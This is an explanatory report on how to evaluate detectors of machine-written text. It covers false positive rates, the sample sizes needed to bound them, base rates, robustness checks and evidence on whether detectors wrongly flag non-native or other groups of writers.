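Keeping every old detector in use causes more human writing to be wrongly flagged. Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, and flagged an abstract if any detector did. This wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on rewrites from all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

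Pangram 3.3.2 made the same tradeoff. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's as fully human. Pangram retired that version on September 30, 2026, soon after the test, so its successor would need a new test.

One warning sign requires no verdicts. Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each pair of models used each word. The more two models differed in word use, the worse detectors transferred between them (rank correlation −0.85). A developer could make this comparison the day a new model appears. It would show which models most need a proper test, but not how well the detector would do on them.

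### How many human texts are enough?

If a detector's true false positive rate is r, the probability that it flags none of n independent human texts is (1 − r)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when r is about 3/n, so at 95% confidence, a test with no false positives on n texts rules out only rates above about 3/n. Pangram 4.1 had no false positives on 9,687 human documents in the test by Desai and colleagues, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.03%.

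With smaller samples, the true false positive rate could be much higher than the measured one. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, reports a false positive rate of zero for both Pangram and GPTZero, but it used only 200 human texts, so the true rate could be 1.5%. Confirming the 0.0041% that Pangram claims would require testing it on about 73,000 human texts without a single false positive.

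A threshold for a very low false positive rate also depends on very few texts. *SnapJudge* (2026), which introduces a detector for mathematical writing, used 3,000 human passages to set a threshold for Pangram 4 at a 0.1% false positive rate. That rate allows three false positives, so the few highest-scoring passages determined the threshold. The true false positive rate at that threshold could plausibly be as high as 0.26%.

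These calculations assume that the texts are independent and resemble the ones the detector will judge. Ten essays by one student may share a habit that misleads the detector, so they can provide little more evidence than one essay.

The risk of at least one false flag also grows with the number of texts a person submits. If a detector with a 1% false positive rate checks 40 essays that a student wrote, the student has a 33% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. At a rate of 0.03%, the chance is 1.2%.

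How much to trust a flag also depends on what share of the texts are machine-written, as in Schnell's example of 10,000 essays. The table shows how often a flag is right if the detector catches 97% of machine-written texts.

| Share of texts that are machine-written | Flags that are right at 1% FPR | Flags that are right at 0.03% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 97% |
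| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 76% |

A record of no false flags on 9,687 texts is therefore strong evidence that a flag is correct where machine writing is common. But where only one text in 1,000 is machine-written, nearly a quarter of flags could still be wrong.

Users seldom know the share in advance, but they can estimate it from the share of texts the detector flags:

share machine-written = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

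If a detector with a true positive rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 5% of a school's essays, about 4.2% of all the essays are machine-written and about 81% of the flags are correct. These estimates hold only if the detector has the same two rates at that school. If the students write in a way that raises the false positive rate to 5%, the detector could flag just as many essays even if none were machine-written.

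### Checks without a judge of authorship

A school or journal can test a detector on its own kind of text without asking anyone to guess who wrote what. For example, it could pay 300 people to write essays under observation, without access to a language model, and then run the detector on the essays. If the detector flagged none, the tester could rule out a false positive rate above 1% for such essays. But people may write differently in a supervised hour than over a week at home, and the participants may not include the writers most at risk of a false flag. The test also doesn't measure how often the detector misses machine-written text.

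Testers can estimate how often a detector misses machine-written text by planting some themselves. A university could slip 100 machine-written essays into a batch of real submissions without telling the person who runs the detector. If the detector caught 90, its true catch rate for essays of this kind would probably be between 82% and 95%. However, the tester's choice of generator and prompt can determine the result. Pangram 3.3.2 would have looked good if tested on planted abstracts from GPT-5, but nearly useless on abstracts from Muse-Glimmer. Planted texts may also lack the disguises people use to evade detection.

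Submissions from before ChatGPT provide a further check. In the admissions study, Pangram's "AI" label wrongly flagged 0.3% of applicants from those years, and GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" label wrongly flagged 0.8%. By 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. Detector error can't easily explain such a steep rise after ChatGPT's release. But the rise could hide a low rate of false positives among recent applicants, whose writing may have changed since then.

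The tester can also change a text in ways that don't affect who wrote it and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. For example, if 3% of verdicts change, the detector's average error rate over the two versions is at least 1.5%. The tester can calculate this minimum without knowing who wrote the texts.

Small changes in formatting can change a detector's verdict. In the Russian study, removing emphasis markers left the wording intact but changed which lines the software treated as headings. Every model the test applied to then switched from a confident "machine" verdict to "human". In the admissions study, removing formatting, headers and essay questions changed the labels of 2.7% of essays, mostly from AI to non-AI. Some of these changes may have been corrections, since the applicants didn't write the essay questions.

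Splitting a document can reveal other faults. The RoBERTa detectors that Shen's team trained read only the first 512 tokens, so a document with a human opening could pass as human even if a machine wrote the rest. Judging the second half separately would expose this. The check is less informative for a detector that already works in pieces. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), which used Pangram to look for machine text in financial analysts' reports, explains that Pangram divides documents of more than 400 words into windows and combines the verdicts, so cutting a long report in half would mostly test how it combines them. Short pieces also contain less evidence, and different people may have written them, so some disagreement between pieces is reasonable.

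Stability doesn't imply accuracy, because a detector can pass all these tests perfectly by labeling every text as human-written, or by making the same mistake about every version of a text.

Testers can check a detector that estimates how much of a text is machine-written by running it on texts whose machine-written share is known. The estimate should rise with that share. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* used its series of text versions to test Claude Haiku, a small language model, as a detector and found opposite results for two kinds of text.

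| Kind of text | Accuracy on human originals | Accuracy after the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 96.4% | 30.7% |
| Abstracts | 53.2% | 71.7% |

The model missed most of the machine-generated text in reports and misclassified nearly half of the untouched human writing in abstracts. Averaging the results for reports and abstracts would partly hide both problems.

Testing a detector on known mixtures shows only how it handles texts mixed in the same way. A writer who argues with a chatbot and keeps a few of its phrases produces a different kind of mixture, and the exact share of machine-written text in it may be impossible to record. When the mixture is a batch of whole texts, the detector may also flag the right number but the wrong texts. For example, if 100 of 1,000 texts are machine-written and the detector flags exactly 100, some of those may be human-written.

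### Whom detectors wrongly flag

People who can't recognise machine writing can still compare a detector's false positive rates between groups of writers. To do so, they need texts that people certainly wrote and some information about the writers.

Liang's 2023 experiment made this a public issue. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) recall in *Different Time, Different Language* that its seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English essays by Chinese test-takers but only 5.1% of essays by American pupils. The pupils were about 14 and wrote for a different purpose, so language may not explain the whole gap. All seven detectors flagged the same 19.8% of the test-takers' essays, so using several detectors would not have protected those writers.

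Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech with three types of detector and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. Their simplest detector, which used word frequencies, wrongly flagged 8.7% of 450 non-native essays and 6.2% of 450 native ones, a difference that chance could explain. For advanced writers, both rates were 24.1%, but each group had only 29 essays. The non-native Czech essays were less predictable than the native ones, apparently because grammatical errors are more common in a language with so many word endings. On Liang's English essays, the team confirmed that the non-native writing was more predictable.

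The kind of text affected false positives far more than the writer's first language did. The same word-frequency detector wrongly flagged 80.2% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT. An audit only for bias against non-native writers would have missed the detector's worst fault.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers with versions corrected by professional editors. On unedited manuscripts written before ChatGPT's release, the false positive rates of 13 open detectors ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a method based on token ranks. RADAR flagged 88.3%, although it had flagged only 2% of the human articles in Russell's test. Editing lowered one detector's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%, so writers can't count on better English to protect them from being flagged. The study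 shows that many detectors fail on these manuscripts, but without native writers for comparison, it doesn't show that they fail more often than on native writing. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the texts.

Current commercial detectors look better. The admissions study found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who took an English test. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports Turnitin's claim that the gap between native and non-native writers in its own detector exists only in texts under 300 words. The paper is about autistic writers, but the evidence it cites that detectors misjudge them is anecdotal.

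Detectors can also miss machine text more often when it imitates some groups' writing than others'. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four open detectors on more than 200,000 samples grouped by features such as dialect, age and topic, including machine-written versions that imitated each group's style. The detectors caught fewer machine texts in the styles of under-represented groups. This is a different problem from the false accusations Liang described. Nakajima and Mizuno also found that Pangram missed 45.2% of rewritten abstracts in the health sciences but 26.5% in the social sciences.

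The rarer false positives become, the harder it is to tell whether they are equally common across groups. Suppose the true rate is 0.3% of applicants in one group and 0.6% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an auditor would need about 7,800 applicants in each group, more than the admissions study had in all six years. Records of successful appeals could help, since each one identifies a writer whom the detector probably flagged wrongly. But they would leave out wrongly flagged writers who had kept no drafts or never appealed.
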